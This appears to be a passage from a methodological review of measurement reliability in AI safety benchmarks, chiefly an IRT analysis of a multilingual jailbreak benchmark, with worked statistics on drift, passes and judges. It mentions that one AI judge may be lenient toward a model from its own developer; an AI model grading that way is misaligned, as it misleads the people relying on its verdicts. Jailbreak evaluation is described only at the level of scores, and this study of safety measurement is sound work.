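Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured ordinary randomness and change over time so that they could detect when a provider had replaced one model with another. They collected responses again from 16 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, using 500 preselected items for each. How often the results changed depended heavily on the scoring method. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests scored by a classifier, the median endpoint's results changed on 2.8% of items. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, the median was 25%. TruthfulQA's scoring method measures how similar an answer is to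 reference answers and applies a cutoff, so a small change in wording can turn a pass into a fail.

If a model answers an item safely with probability p, two passes disagree on that item with probability 2p(1 − p). The variance of a single answer is p(1 − p), so half the disagreement rate is the average variance across items. On a benchmark of 500 items, a disagreement rate of 2.8% implies a standard error of 0.5 percentage points in the overall safe rate from randomness alone, and a rate of 25% implies 1.6 percentage points.

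One endpoint's TruthfulQA results differed from its results two months earlier on 33.6% of items, whereas ordinary resampling would have changed about 2.0%. The model's behavior had clearly changed under the same name. This conclusion depends on the endpoint's own baseline, because 33.6% would be much weaker evidence if its results normally differed on 25% of items, as the median endpoint's do.

The repeated passes also showed that two catalog entries probably led to the same model. Their answers differed on 8.0–9.4% of items, slightly less than the 10.0–10.2% on which each entry's own answers differed between passes. An IRT pool that included both entries would probably count one model twice.

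To separate randomness from drift, a researcher can collect half the passes in one session and the other half several weeks later. Suppose sets of passes correlate at 0.95 within each session but at 0.80 across sessions. Randomness alone would lower a perfect correlation to 0.95, so the underlying values in the two sessions correlate at about 0.80/0.95, or 0.84. The researcher should also compare the raw safe-response rates to catch a uniform shift.

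A hosted judge can change between sessions too. Rescoring the first session's stored answers with the current judge shows whether it has. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) recommends recording version identifiers and access dates, keeping raw outputs, and using open-weight models where feasible.

### Choosing between more items and more passes

Generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory, estimates several sources of error at once and predicts how reliable a different design would be. For a benchmark with repeated passes, it treats each answer as a sum:

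answer = overall average + model effect + item effect + model-by-item effect + pass effect

Here, "model" means one configuration. The model effect is how much safer or less safe the configuration is than average, and the item effect is how much easier or harder the item is than average. The model-by-item effect is a configuration's particular strength or weakness on one item, and the pass effect is the random variation in a single draw. The variance of each effect is called a variance component.

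Suppose a pilot study runs 20 configurations on 100 items, with two passes. These made-up results are enough to estimate all four components:

| Component | Calculation from the pilot | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The two passes disagree in 6% of cells. Half of that is the variance. | 0.030 |
| Model-by-item | After averaging the two passes and removing the model and item averages, a variance of 0.045 remains. Half the pass component (0.015) is noise. | 0.030 |
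| Model | The configurations' safe rates have a variance of 0.00445, of which 0.00045 comes from the two components above. | 0.004 |
| Item | The items' safe rates have a variance of 0.02225, of which 0.00225 comes from the same two components. | 0.020 |

The next step is to predict the reliability of the configurations' safe rates for any number of items and passes:

reliability = V(model) / (V(model) + V(model-by-item) / items + V(pass) / (items × passes))

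The item component does not appear because every configuration answers the same items, so a hard set lowers all their scores together.

| Items | Passes | Answers per configuration | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.97 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.93 |

For the same 500 answers, new items improve reliability more than repeated passes do. Even unlimited passes over the original 100 items could not raise reliability above 0.93, because they don't reduce the error from the choice of items. New items are the better choice for any benchmark with some model-by-item variance. With a fixed number of answers, the model-by-item term shrinks as the number of items grows, while the pass term stays the same.

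But new items may cost much more than new answers, because someone has to write and check them. If preparing one item costs c times as much as running it once on every configuration, the cheapest way to reach a given reliability is to use about √(c × V(pass) / V(model-by-item)) passes. The two variances are equal here, so if c = 25, the cheapest choice is about five passes.

Item difficulty is estimated across configurations, so its reliability depends on the number of configurations instead of the number of items. With 16 unrelated models and one pass, the items' safe rates would have a reliability of 0.84. Ten passes would raise it to 0.91. One pass with 32 models would also give 0.91, with a fifth as many answers as ten passes with 16 models.

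The same components show why a pass-to-pass coefficient can overstate a benchmark's reliability. Both passes use the same items, so a configuration's weaknesses on particular items recur and count as real differences between configurations. On the 100-item benchmark, two single passes would correlate at about 0.93, although the reliability for new items is 0.87. The higher figure is appropriate only when those 100 items are all that is of interest. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* notes that most evaluations are meant to measure an underlying ability instead.

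Kishore shows a similar gap with simulated data in which language models rate English learners' written requests. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed at 0.91 to 0.94. When differences between models and between wordings of the rating instructions counted as error, the reliability of a single rating fell to 0.74. Five runs raised it only to 0.78, while four ratings from two models and two wordings reached 0.88. Because the models here are raters, the result applies most directly to the judge in a safety study.

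Adding items or passes cannot correct for a judge that favors some models over others. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that this error limits reliability, and that only adding judges can raise the limit. If the error had a variance of 0.0005 in our example, a benchmark with one judge could not exceed a reliability of 0.89.

These calculations apply to raw safe rates and are only a rough guide for θ, because a 2PL fit explains part of the model-by-item variance through α. The variance components also depend on which prompts and judges the pilot includes, so *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* recommends using such estimates to find the largest sources of error, not to set a design mechanically.

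### Token probabilities in place of repeated runs

Repeated passes estimate the probability of an answer by sampling the model's response many times. On a multiple-choice test, some models provide that probability directly, and Takayama and Shimizu use it in a method called fractional-response IRT.

An ordinary 2PL fit looks for the parameters that minimize the sum, over all answers, of:

−[x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P)]

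Here x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the probability that the 2PL predicts. Takayama and Shimizu replace x with the probability that the language model assigned to the correct option. If that probability is 0.9, the answer counts as nine-tenths correct and one-tenth wrong. Averaging over infinitely many passes would give the same result, because x would be 1 on 90% of them. The method also accepts ordinary binary answers, so models whose probabilities are unavailable can be included in the same fit.

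In simulations with 100 items and 100 test-takers with binary answers, adding 50 test-takers with probabilities reduced the errors in α and β slightly more than adding another 100 with binary answers. But when the simulations started with 100 test-takers with probabilities, adding a few with binary answers at first increased the errors. The method gives a noisy 0 or 1 the same weight as a much more precise probability. The size of the advantage from using probabilities depends on how little noise the simulation assigned to them.

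Real token probabilities can also be noisy. Takayama and Shimizu cite a report that GPT-4 Turbo returned different values for identical queries, even at temperature zero with a fixed seed. Like extra passes, token probabilities make each test-taker's responses more precise but don't add test-takers.

The method has limited use for safety benchmarks. It would suit a multiple-choice test such as WMDP, on models whose probabilities are available. Many commercial models do not provide them, and a reasoning model writes intermediate steps before it answers, so no single next-token probability gives the probability of its final choice. On MultiJail or HarmBench, the answers are free text, and a model can word a refusal in many ways. A researcher could use the judge's probability for the label "safe" instead, but that would measure the judge's uncertainty about one answer. Estimating how often the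 model would answer differently still requires running the prompt again.

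## The published figures for 61 model configurations on a multilingual jailbreak benchmark

Zhang and colleagues published split-half and pass-to-pass reliability coefficients for the IRT model they fitted to MultiJail, and also tested how much the results depend on the random seed. Nearly all the coefficients are above 0.9. Their interpretation depends on what each pair of fits had in common, which the paper doesn't make entirely clear.

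### The data

Zhang and colleagues tested closed models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek). They planned to run each of 16 base models at four sampling settings, with temperatures of 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Three Claude configurations are missing, which leaves 61 of the planned 64. MultiJail has 3,150 items in ten languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Running every item ten times on each configuration gives 1,921,500 responses, reported as 1.9 million in the paper's abstract.

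GPT-5.2 judged each response on a scale from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (clear refusal). Scores of 4 and 5 counted as safe, and lower scores as unsafe. Invalid or absent responses, 0.7% of the total, counted as missing data.

### A separate term for each source of difficulty

The model extends the 2PL with terms for language:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- θ is the configuration's general safety.
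- δ is how much safer the configuration is in the prompt's language than in English. It is negative if the configuration is less safe there.
- β is the prompt's difficulty in English.
- γ is the extra difficulty of the language, the same for every prompt.
- τ is the cross-lingual gap, the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language that β and γ do not explain.
- α is the prompt's discrimination, the same in all ten languages.

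Suppose a configuration has θ = 0.9 and, in Swahili, δ = −0.2. A prompt has β = −1.0 and α = 2, and Swahili has γ = 0.1. If τ is zero, the probability of a safe response is σ(2 × [0.7 − (−0.9)]) = σ(3.2), or 0.96. If τ is 0.5, the probability falls to σ(2.2), or 0.90.

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there. In every other language, the data alone do not determine γ and τ separately. For example, raising γ for Swahili by 0.3 and lowering every Swahili τ by 0.3 leaves every probability the same. Zhang and colleagues used anchor prompts and a sparse prior to address this.

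The anchors are 40 prompts whose relative difficulty seems to change little between languages. The researchers first dropped every prompt with a safe-response rate below 5% or above 95%. For each remaining prompt, they computed Lord's χ², a statistic that compares the prompt's IRT parameters in two groups, here English and one other language. They averaged it over the languages and kept the 40 prompts with the lowest values. Each anchor's τ has a narrow normal prior, N(0, 0.01), which keeps it close to zero. If γ for Swahili were 0.3 too high, the model would predict too many unsafe answers to all 40 anchors in Swahili, and their τ values could not offset the error.

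The gaps for the other 275 prompts have a horseshoe prior. Each gap follows a normal distribution around zero with its own width, and most widths are small but a few can be very large. Small gaps with weak support in the data shrink almost to zero, while large, well-supported gaps stay nearly unchanged. With this prior, the correlation between γ and τ was only 0.081 in absolute value. On a subset of XSafety, another multilingual benchmark, it was 0.175, compared with 0.353 under a normal prior.

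torch_measure, a Python library for measuring AI systems, contains a version of the study's model with slightly different priors. In AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.models.multifacet_twopl* (2026), τ has a Student-t prior with one degree of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with very long tails, and its width at the anchors is 0.01. Under that prior, an anchor has about a 1.3% chance of a gap larger than 0.5 in either direction. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.01 makes such a gap practically impossible. The library's version may not be the one that produced the published coefficients.

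### The coefficients

| Parameter | Split-half r | Pass-to-pass r, mean | Pass-to-pass r, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability (θ) | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.993–0.995 |
| Difficulty (β) | 0.985 | 0.975 | 0.974–0.977 |
| Cross-lingual gap (τ) | 0.904 | 0.892 | 0.886–0.895 |

Zhang and colleagues also found that 90 of the 100 largest cross-lingual gaps stayed in the top 100 when they changed the random seed of the fit. The data were the same each time, so this result concerns only the fitting procedure. Variational inference, the approximate method they used, draws random samples as it searches for the best parameters, so two runs can stop at slightly different values. The overlap is far greater than chance would give, but about ten places on the list still depend on the seed. The same fitting noise contributes to the disagreement between halves and between passes.

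The paper gives no reliability coefficient for α, although an unstable α would make the sizes of the gaps unstable too. In the formula, α multiplies the gap, τ, so a given difference in log-odds produces a larger gap when α is small. The estimated discriminations ranged from 0.27 to 8.11, with a mean of 2.63. A prompt whose log-odds of a safe answer are 0.5 lower than expected in Thai would have a gap of 0.19 at the mean α but 1.85 at the lowest.

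Using one α for all ten languages may also create gaps. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* reports that a mathematics problem's discrimination in one language hardly predicts its discrimination in another. If the same is true of jailbreak prompts, the shared α will fit some languages badly, and τ will absorb part of the error. Both halves would contain that error, so comparing them would not reveal it.

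### Why the cross-lingual gap is the least stable

The estimate of a gap for one prompt in one language comes mainly from 610 answers, ten from each configuration, while each θ is estimated from 31,500. The prompt's β also has only 610 answers in English, but the nine translations help estimate it because the horseshoe prior assumes that most gaps are close to zero.

A gap is also a difference between two noisy estimates. Suppose we estimated each prompt's difficulty separately in English and in Thai, with the same reliability, r, in both languages, and the two sets of estimates correlated at c. If both sets have a variance of 1 and independent errors, their difference has a variance of 2(1 − c), of which 2(1 − r) is error. The reliability of the difference is therefore:

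1 − (1 − r)/(1 − c) = (r − c)/(1 − c)

With r = 0.985 and c = 0.84, this gives 0.91. Subtraction removes most of the real variation, which the two languages share, but the errors add up. The example shows how β can have a reliability of 0.985 while τ's is close to 0.90, although 0.84 is only illustrative and the multilingual model doesn't compute τ by simple subtraction.

### What the researchers may have split

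Zhang and colleagues do not state, in the text or the captions, what they divided in two for the split-half check. The results rule out some possibilities, because each of the three parameters needs two estimates, one from each half. In the table below, "cell" means all ten answers that one configuration gave to one prompt in one language.

| Unit split | Estimates of θ | Estimates of β and τ | What the coefficients would reflect |
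|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Two | One | Impossible for β and τ |
| Configurations only | One | Two | Impossible for θ |
| Passes or individual answers | Two | Two | Randomness in the answers |
| Cells | Two | Two | Randomness in the answers, plus each configuration's particular strengths and weaknesses |
| Prompts for θ, configurations for β and τ | Two | Two | Choice of prompts for θ, choice of configurations for β and τ, plus randomness in the answers |

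Splitting individual answers at random would be almost the same as splitting passes. All ten answers in a given cell have only a 1 in 512 chance of landing in the same half, so both fits would include nearly every configuration's answers to nearly every prompt. A coefficient of 0.904 for τ would then mean that the same 61 configurations would show much the same gaps on a rerun, but it would not establish whether other models have those gaps.

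A split by cell would be a harder test, because the two halves would contain different sets of about 30 configurations for each prompt in each language. The two estimates of a gap would agree only if the gap appeared in both sets. But the four settings of a base model would all fall in the same half only one time in eight, so most base models would still contribute to both estimates.

The published figures would support the broadest conclusions if the researchers split the data separately for different parameters, as Cong and colleagues did for models grading student answers. The 0.995 for θ would then show that the ranking holds for other prompts of the same kind, provided that all ten versions of each prompt were in the same half. The coefficients for β and τ would show that those estimates hold for other configurations, but would extend to unrelated models only if the researchers also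 kept all configurations of each base model in one half.

The library does not show how the study split the answers. Its fitting function takes a list of answers, each with a configuration, a prompt and a language but no pass number, so a researcher could use it to fit any subset of them. torch_measure's *Psychometric Metrics* includes functions for Cronbach's alpha, variance components and intraclass correlations, but none for a split-half or pass-to-pass check. The study's own repository may contain the script that made the split.

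The split-half coefficients look most like they came from splitting passes or individual answers. All three are within about 0.01 of the pass-to-pass means, as we would expect if both checks mainly measured randomness in the answers. The split by models in the grading study gave a correlation of only 0.79 for difficulty, although each half had just eight or nine models. A split by configuration might also reach 0.985 here, because each half would have about 30 configurations and both would contain near-copies of the same base models, so this evidence is not conclusive. Until someone confirms what was split, it is safest to treat the split-half coefficients as evidence only about randomness in the answers.

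One sentence in the paper would have prevented the uncertainty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* states that its researchers randomly split the pool of language models three times for each language. It also reports that, in a version of the IRT model that allows for guessing, the standard deviation of α fell from 0.549 in the full pool to 0.445 in the halves, as we would expect if the prior had more influence on smaller samples.

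### Three partitions and an ambiguous range

The pass-to-pass coefficients come from "three independent partitions", which could mean either of two designs that each give three correlations. The researchers may have split the ten passes into two sets of five, in three different ways. Or they may have made three disjoint sets of three or four passes and compared each pair of sets.

We can check both designs against the split-half results if we assume that the split-half check compared five passes with five. Three more comparisons of that kind should give similar values, but the split-half coefficients for β and τ, 0.985 and 0.904, are above the highest pass-to-pass values, 0.977 and 0.895. For three disjoint sets of about 3.3 passes each, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.993 for θ, 0.978 for β and 0.863 for τ. The predictions for θ and β are close to the published means, but the one for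 τ is too low. Fitting noise could explain this, because it doesn't grow when there are fewer passes. Three disjoint sets therefore fit the published figures slightly better, but this conclusion depends on the assumption about the split-half check, which may be wrong.

The range for τ is also ambiguous. The paper's table gives 0.886 and 0.895 as the lowest and highest correlations over the three partitions, but the caption of a figure showing the stability of τ "for each language" gives the same range. The extremes over partitions and over nine languages are unlikely to match to three decimal places, so the range probably describes partitions, with all the languages pooled.

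If so, the stability of τ may vary more between languages than the range suggests. Javanese had the largest gaps, averaging 0.89 in size compared with 0.54 in Chinese, and its answers were among the least certain. A pooled correlation could hide a lower value for one language.

Pooling can also raise a correlation when languages have different average gaps, but the effect must be small here. Zhang and colleagues found that language and harm category together explained only 8.2% of the variance in τ. Even if both fits reproduced that 8.2% perfectly, the correlation for the remaining variance would be (0.892 − 0.082)/(1 − 0.082), or 0.88.

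### What the full data would give

Zhang and colleagues did not correct the split-half coefficients to account for splitting the data in half. If the halves are parallel, the Spearman–Brown formula raises θ from 0.995 to 0.997, β from 0.985 to 0.992 and τ from 0.904 to 0.95. The corrected τ value is probably a little too high, because doubling the number of answers would not halve the fitting noise.

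If the halves had five passes each, the formula also gives a reliability of about 0.65 for τ from a single pass. The researchers ran only one pass for the XSafety comparison, with 53 configurations and 3,080 prompts. If answers vary as much on XSafety as on MultiJail, the XSafety gaps are much less reliable than the MultiJail gaps, and failing to find the MultiJail pattern on XSafety would be weak evidence against that pattern.

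### Sixty-one configurations or sixteen models

Reliability coefficients have sampling error, as Sung and Liu emphasize, but the paper gives no confidence intervals for its coefficients. For the reliability of θ, the standard formula gives a 95% interval of 0.992 to 0.997 if we count 61 independent test-takers, and 0.985 to 0.998 if we count 16.

Sixteen is the better sample size, because different settings of one base model had almost the same θ. Their language-specific abilities, δ, were nearly as similar, with an intraclass correlation of 0.977 overall and 0.926 in Italian, the lowest of any language. The bootstrap function in torch_measure resamples test-takers one at a time, so a researcher would have to change it to resample base models here. Even with the wider interval, θ is clearly very stable in this pool.

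Zhang and colleagues keep all 61 configurations because they conclude that the settings of one base model share a core safety profile but each add information. On individual prompts, results from these settings agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' κ (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.48 and 0.76. Some of this disagreement would also appear between two passes at the same setting, so for estimating β and τ, the extra settings work more like extra passes than like extra models.

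The high reliability of θ depends little on the least safe models. The standard deviation of θ is about 0.70, and the eight non-reasoning Grok configurations account for roughly half of the variance. Without them, reliability would still be about 0.99 if the errors stayed the same.

But even this precision is not enough to compare sampling settings. With a standard deviation of 0.70, a split-half correlation of 0.995 implies an error of about 0.05 in each half and 0.035 in the full data. The scores of two equally safe settings would then differ by about 0.04 on average. The observed average difference between settings of the same base model was 0.044, so most of these differences could be noise. At least one base model is probably an exception, because its settings' scores covered a range of 0.191, which is too wide for errors of this size to explain.

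The refit with one configuration per base model hardly changed the ranking, but it changed the θ estimates by 0.584 on average, more than half a standard deviation. The new and old estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.999, so the change must be mostly a shift or stretch of the whole scale. A safety threshold set at a particular θ in one fit would therefore mean something different in the other.

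### A few very large gaps

The largest cross-lingual gap the paper lists, 8.56, is for the hot-wiring prompt described earlier. The 100 largest gaps averaged 3.72 in size, compared with 0.48 for the rest. We estimate from these averages and the averages for each quarter of the gaps that the top 100, about 3% of all prompt-language pairs, contribute about half of the total sum of squares.

Pearson's r gives these pairs the same large share of the weight. If both halves reproduced the top 100 gaps perfectly, the other gaps would need to correlate at only about 0.81 to give the published 0.904. A correlation of 0.81 is still fairly high, but it is a better guide to an ordinary gap.

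The same averages imply a standard deviation of about 0.93 for τ, which gives an error of about 0.3 in each half and 0.2 in the full data. A gap of 5 is far larger than this error, but the median gap of 0.46 is only a little more than twice the error in the full data, so researchers can be much more confident about the extreme gaps than about a typical one. If the split tested only randomness in the answers, the error for new models would be larger.

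The horseshoe prior can increase the influence of extreme gaps on the correlation between halves. Suppose very large gaps contribute 0.5 to the variance of τ and both halves reproduce them perfectly. Ordinary gaps contribute another 0.4, half of it noise, so they correlate at 0.5 between the halves. The overall correlation is (0.5 + 0.2)/(0.5 + 0.4), or 0.78. If the prior halves the ordinary gaps and leaves the large ones unchanged, the overall correlation rises to (0.5 + 0.05)/(0.5 + 0.1), or 0.92, even though the ordinary gaps still correlate at only 0.5. Refitting both halves with a normal prior would show how much of the published 0.904 comes from this effect.

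### The anchors are the same in every fit

The prior holds 360 gaps near zero, one for each of the 40 anchors in each of nine languages. Another 315 gaps, in English, are exactly zero by definition. Together these make up 21% of all pairs, and they agree between any two fits regardless of the data. This hardly affects a correlation as long as the average gap is close to zero, because values near the average add almost nothing to the covariance or the variances. But a mean absolute difference that included all these pairs would come out about a fifth too small.

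The choice of anchors is a bigger problem. Suppose the 40 anchors are 0.3 easier in Swahili than most prompts. The fit would then set γ for Swahili about 0.3 too low and compensate by setting the gaps for the other 275 prompts about 0.3 too high, although the horseshoe prior would limit this to some extent. If both halves use the same anchors, they share this error and the correlation stays high.

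Zhang and colleagues tested their selection method on simulated data with known gaps, but they did not try other numbers of anchors. They also note that averaging Lord's χ² over languages can miss prompts that are stable in some languages but not in others. A stricter split-half check would select the anchors for each half using only that half's data. If the two sets of anchors differed and the gaps still agreed in both size and order, the choice of anchors would matter little.

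## Deciding what a high or moderate coefficient permits

Researchers often compare a reliability coefficient with a fixed cut-off, usually 0.7 or 0.9. Both numbers come from a textbook by the psychometrician Jum Nunnally. *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria* (Lance, Butts and Michels, 2006) reviews his recommendations. In the 1978 edition, Nunnally accepted 0.70 for the early stages of research, when a rough instrument saves time and effort. He recommended 0.80 for basic research, which compares groups or correlates variables. For important decisions about individual scores, he set a minimum of 0.90 and called 0.95 desirable. He gave no derivation for the 0.70 figure, which had been 0.50 or 0.60 in the 1967 edition.

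Lance and colleagues found 40 journal articles from 2000 to 2004 that cited Nunnally for the 0.70 cut-off. Only four used it for new scales or early research, while 26 used it for basic or applied research, for which Nunnally had recommended at least 0.80. This practice has since spread to AI evaluation. For example, in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) cite Nunnally for accepting a language model as a judge if its reliability is above 0.7.

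The stricter cut-offs have critics too. Sijtsma and van der Ark (2015), in *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited and Practical Recommendations*, call it misguided to treat 0.80 or 0.90 as proof that a test measures individuals precisely. Reliability describes a group of test-takers, whereas the precision of one score depends on its standard error:

standard error = S√(1 − reliability)

S is the standard deviation of the estimates. If errors are normal and equally large for every model, we can also calculate how often two models come out in the wrong order:

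| Reliability | Standard error | Wrong order if true abilities differ by 1 S | Wrong order if they differ by 0.25 S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.55 S | 10% | 37% |
| 0.80 | 0.45 S | 6% | 35% |
| 0.90 | 0.32 S | 1% | 29% |
| 0.95 | 0.22 S | 0.1% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.10 S | under 0.1% | 4% |

A reliability of 0.90 is ample for telling apart two models that differ by a full standard deviation, but if they differ by only a quarter of one, the scores will put them in the right order only moderately more often than chance.

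### Matching the coefficient to the use

A reliability of 0.80 to 0.90 is usually enough to rank models that differ widely, but it has to come from a split of the items if the ranking should hold for new prompts.

Separating close models requires the standard error for those models, because a coefficient calculated from models with a wide range of scores can be high even when the error is larger than the gap between two of them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues examined whether a 40-item test could separate each of the 8,911 pairs among 134 models on at least one of eight benchmarks. It separated 99.5% of the pairs, but this is less impressive than it sounds because each pair had eight chances to differ. Of the 41 pairs it could not separate, 24 were versions or sizes of a model from the same developer.

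Even in those 41 pairs, the two models gave different results on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. Anyone who replaces one model with another of equal θ should therefore compare the two models' answers item by item.

Group averages can be precise even when the individual estimates are not, because independent errors partly cancel. At a reliability of 0.70, the standard error of one estimate is 0.55 S, but the error in an average of 25 estimates is 0.11 S. A precise average can still mislead if a few extreme values dominate it. In the MultiJail study, native speakers rated the translations of 945 prompts into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and Zhang and colleagues compared the ratings with the cross-lingual gaps (τ). The 40 worst translations had an average gap of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for the good ones. With an error of about 0.2 in each gap, the error in an average of 40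 is about 0.03. But two Bengali prompts, with gaps of 8.20 and 5.19, contribute more than half of the 0.58. Without them, the average would be about 0.26.

Singling out individual prompts requires the most reliability, because the top of any noisy ranking contains too many prompts placed there by estimation error, as happened with discrimination on AdvBench. False alarms matter less when a native speaker rereads each selected prompt, which takes a few minutes, than when a script deletes the selected prompts, including good ones.

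Native speakers examined the 50 largest gaps among the 945 rated translations and found severe mistranslations in six. Chance alone would have put about two poor translations among the 50. Of the 30 prompts with perfect translations, 12 had a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to US Social Security numbers. A large, stable gap is a good reason to read a prompt, but the cause can't be determined from the gap alone.

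### Could noise explain the weak link with translation quality?

Moderate reliability is a particular problem for studies that find little or no relationship between two quantities, because noise can hide a real one. The rule already used to correct correlations for noise, known as the attenuation formula, gives the size of the effect for two measures, X and Y, whose errors are unrelated:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

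If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.40 appears as 0.20, and detecting it takes about four times as many observations. (The formula does not apply if the errors are related. When one judge supplies both measures, for example, its mistakes can create a correlation.)

Zhang and colleagues found that cross-lingual gaps correlated at only about −0.10 with automated measures of translation quality, so quality accounted for about 1% of the variance in τ. Noise in τ weakens the observed correlation, but with a reliability of 0.90 for τ and a perfect measure of translation quality, the true correlation would still be only −0.105. For noise in τ to reduce a true correlation of −0.50 to −0.10, τ's reliability would have to be 0.04. It is very unlikely to be that low, even if the published coefficient covers only randomness in the answers and τ is much less stable for new models.

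The translation measures are much noisier. On average, their scores correlated with native speakers' ratings at only 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese. The measures agreed somewhat better with each other, at about 0.43 in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. If we take 0.43 as their reliability, the true correlation with τ is −0.16, and translation quality accounts for 2.6% of the variance.

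A stronger correction treats the native speakers' ratings as the truth. Correcting for noise in τ and also dividing by the Bengali agreement of 0.29 gives −0.36. The same calculation with the Chinese agreement gives −1.12, which is impossible for a correlation. Dividing by such a small number magnifies every error in the inputs, so corrections this large are not trustworthy. Lance and colleagues repeat an older warning that the attenuation formula cannot replace good measurement.

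The native speakers' ratings provide a better test because they don't depend on the automated measures. Across the 945 translations, they correlated with τ at −0.010, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.05. Even if the ratings had a reliability of only 0.5, the lower end of that interval would correspond to a true correlation of about −0.11. However, raters saw no notable problem in 89% of the translations, so the ratings vary little, which weakens this test too.

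On XSafety, the average correlation was −0.02, and correcting it for a reliability of about 0.65 in the gaps only changes it to −0.025. Noise in τ therefore does not explain the weak correlation on either benchmark. Poor translation seems to explain a few very large gaps but very little of the rest.

### Errors that both halves share

A high coefficient rules out large random errors, but it doesn't rule out errors that recur. Let S now stand for a systematic error that is the same in both halves:

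X₁ = T + S + E₁ and X₂ = T + S + E₂

If T, S and the random errors are unrelated, the correlation between the halves is:

r = (V_T + V_S) / (V_T + V_S + V_E)

With variances of 0.5 for T, 0.4 for S and 0.1 for E, r is 0.90, although only half of the variance comes from the quantity we wanted to measure. Collecting more data would raise r towards 1 by shrinking E, but would not change S.

Classical test theory counts S as part of the true score and does not specify what the true score consists of. Sijtsma and van der Ark give the example of a health questionnaire whose answers also reflect people's moral views about healthy living and their ability to understand complex wording. Health, moral views and comprehension would all affect the answers similarly if the questionnaire were repeated, so it could be highly reliable.

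For a safety benchmark, the judge is an obvious source of such errors. Zhang and colleagues had two other language models rescore 9,450 stored responses from three configurations that GPT-5.2 had already judged. The answers were the same, so only the judging could change the jailbreak rates:

| Configuration | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Change with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Change with Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
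| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 28–29% | −1.06 points | +3.83 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 6–7% | +1.32 points | +3.14 points |
| DeepSeek Chat | about 3% | −0.84 points | +0.76 points |

All three judges put the configurations in the same order, so we can trust the ranking of these very different models, but not the distances between them. Compared with GPT-5.2, the other two judges put GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek Chat about 60% further apart. They also gave GPT-4o mini a lower safety rating, as we would expect if GPT-5.2 were lenient towards a model from its own developer. Three configurations are too few to establish such leniency, but it would recur in every half and on every pass, so it would not lower either reliability coefficient.

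Two of the researchers also labeled 300 responses by hand. One disagreed with GPT-5.2's safe-or-unsafe verdicts on 3.4% of them and the other on 6.8%. The GPT, Claude and DeepSeek configurations had jailbreak rates between 2.3% and 6.6%, so disagreement was about as common as unsafe answers from these models. It could easily change the order of two models with similar rates.

The judges disagreed on 17.7% of responses for the 100 prompt-language pairs with the largest cross-lingual gaps, compared with 9.8% for the rest. But across all pairs, the correlation between disagreement and gap size was only 0.10, so judging errors don't explain τ in general. Anyone who plans to repair the top 100 pairs should still have a second judge rescore the answers first.

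A researcher can measure the judge's effect on θ in the same way as the effect of randomness, by refitting the IRT model to a second judge's verdicts and correlating the two sets of estimates. If θ correlates at 0.99 between halves but only 0.93 between judges, the judge contributes more error than the choice of prompts or the randomness in the answers. The second judge can grade the stored answers, so no model has to generate new ones.

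### Changing the reference language or the summary score

Some results depend on analysis choices that are the same in every half. In the MultiJail fits, for example, θ is a configuration's safety in English because English is the reference language. Zhang and colleagues refitted the model nine times, each time with a different language as the reference. The θ rankings from different fits correlated at 0.88 on average, well below the split-half figure of 0.995.

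The figure is lower mostly because changing the reference language to Swahili makes θ measure safety in Swahili, and some configurations really are safer in one language than another. A high split-half coefficient for θ therefore supports a ranking by safety in the reference language, but doesn't show that the same ranking holds in every language.

The list of the 100 largest gaps changed more. Two versions shared only about 55 prompts on average, which corresponds to the Jaccard index of 0.38 given earlier. The hot-wiring prompt shows why. Compared with English, it was 8.56 harder in Swahili and 5.03 harder in Italian. With Swahili as the reference, the same difficulties would give gaps of about −8.56 in English and −3.53 in Italian. The prompt would then drop off a list of the largest positive gaps, even though no model had behaved differently.

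Conclusions about groups of prompts held up better. The ranking of harm categories by their average gap among the top 100 prompts correlated at about 0.86 with the original ranking, and child abuse, theft, fraud, substance abuse and weapons stayed near the top. A study could therefore report that large gaps cluster in these categories with more confidence than it could name 100 specific prompts to fix. A list of specific prompts would be safer if it kept only those that appear under several reference languages.

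The choice between θ and the raw safe-response rate can also affect how configurations rank. On MultiJail, the two rankings correlated at 0.81, and 43% of the 61 configurations moved by ten or more places. By contrast, Spagliardi and colleagues found correlations of 0.97 or higher on all six of their benchmarks.

The difference probably comes from the language terms. The raw rate averages over ten languages, while θ leaves out δ, the language-specific part of a configuration's safety. When Zhang and colleagues compared raw rates with θ + δ within each language, agreement was above 0.90 in every language. The 2PL's prompt weights seem to matter less, because abilities from one-parameter and two-parameter fits correlated at 0.977. Someone choosing a model for users in all ten languages may want the raw rate or an average of θ + δ, even if θ is highly reliable.

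### Predicting models and languages left out of the fit

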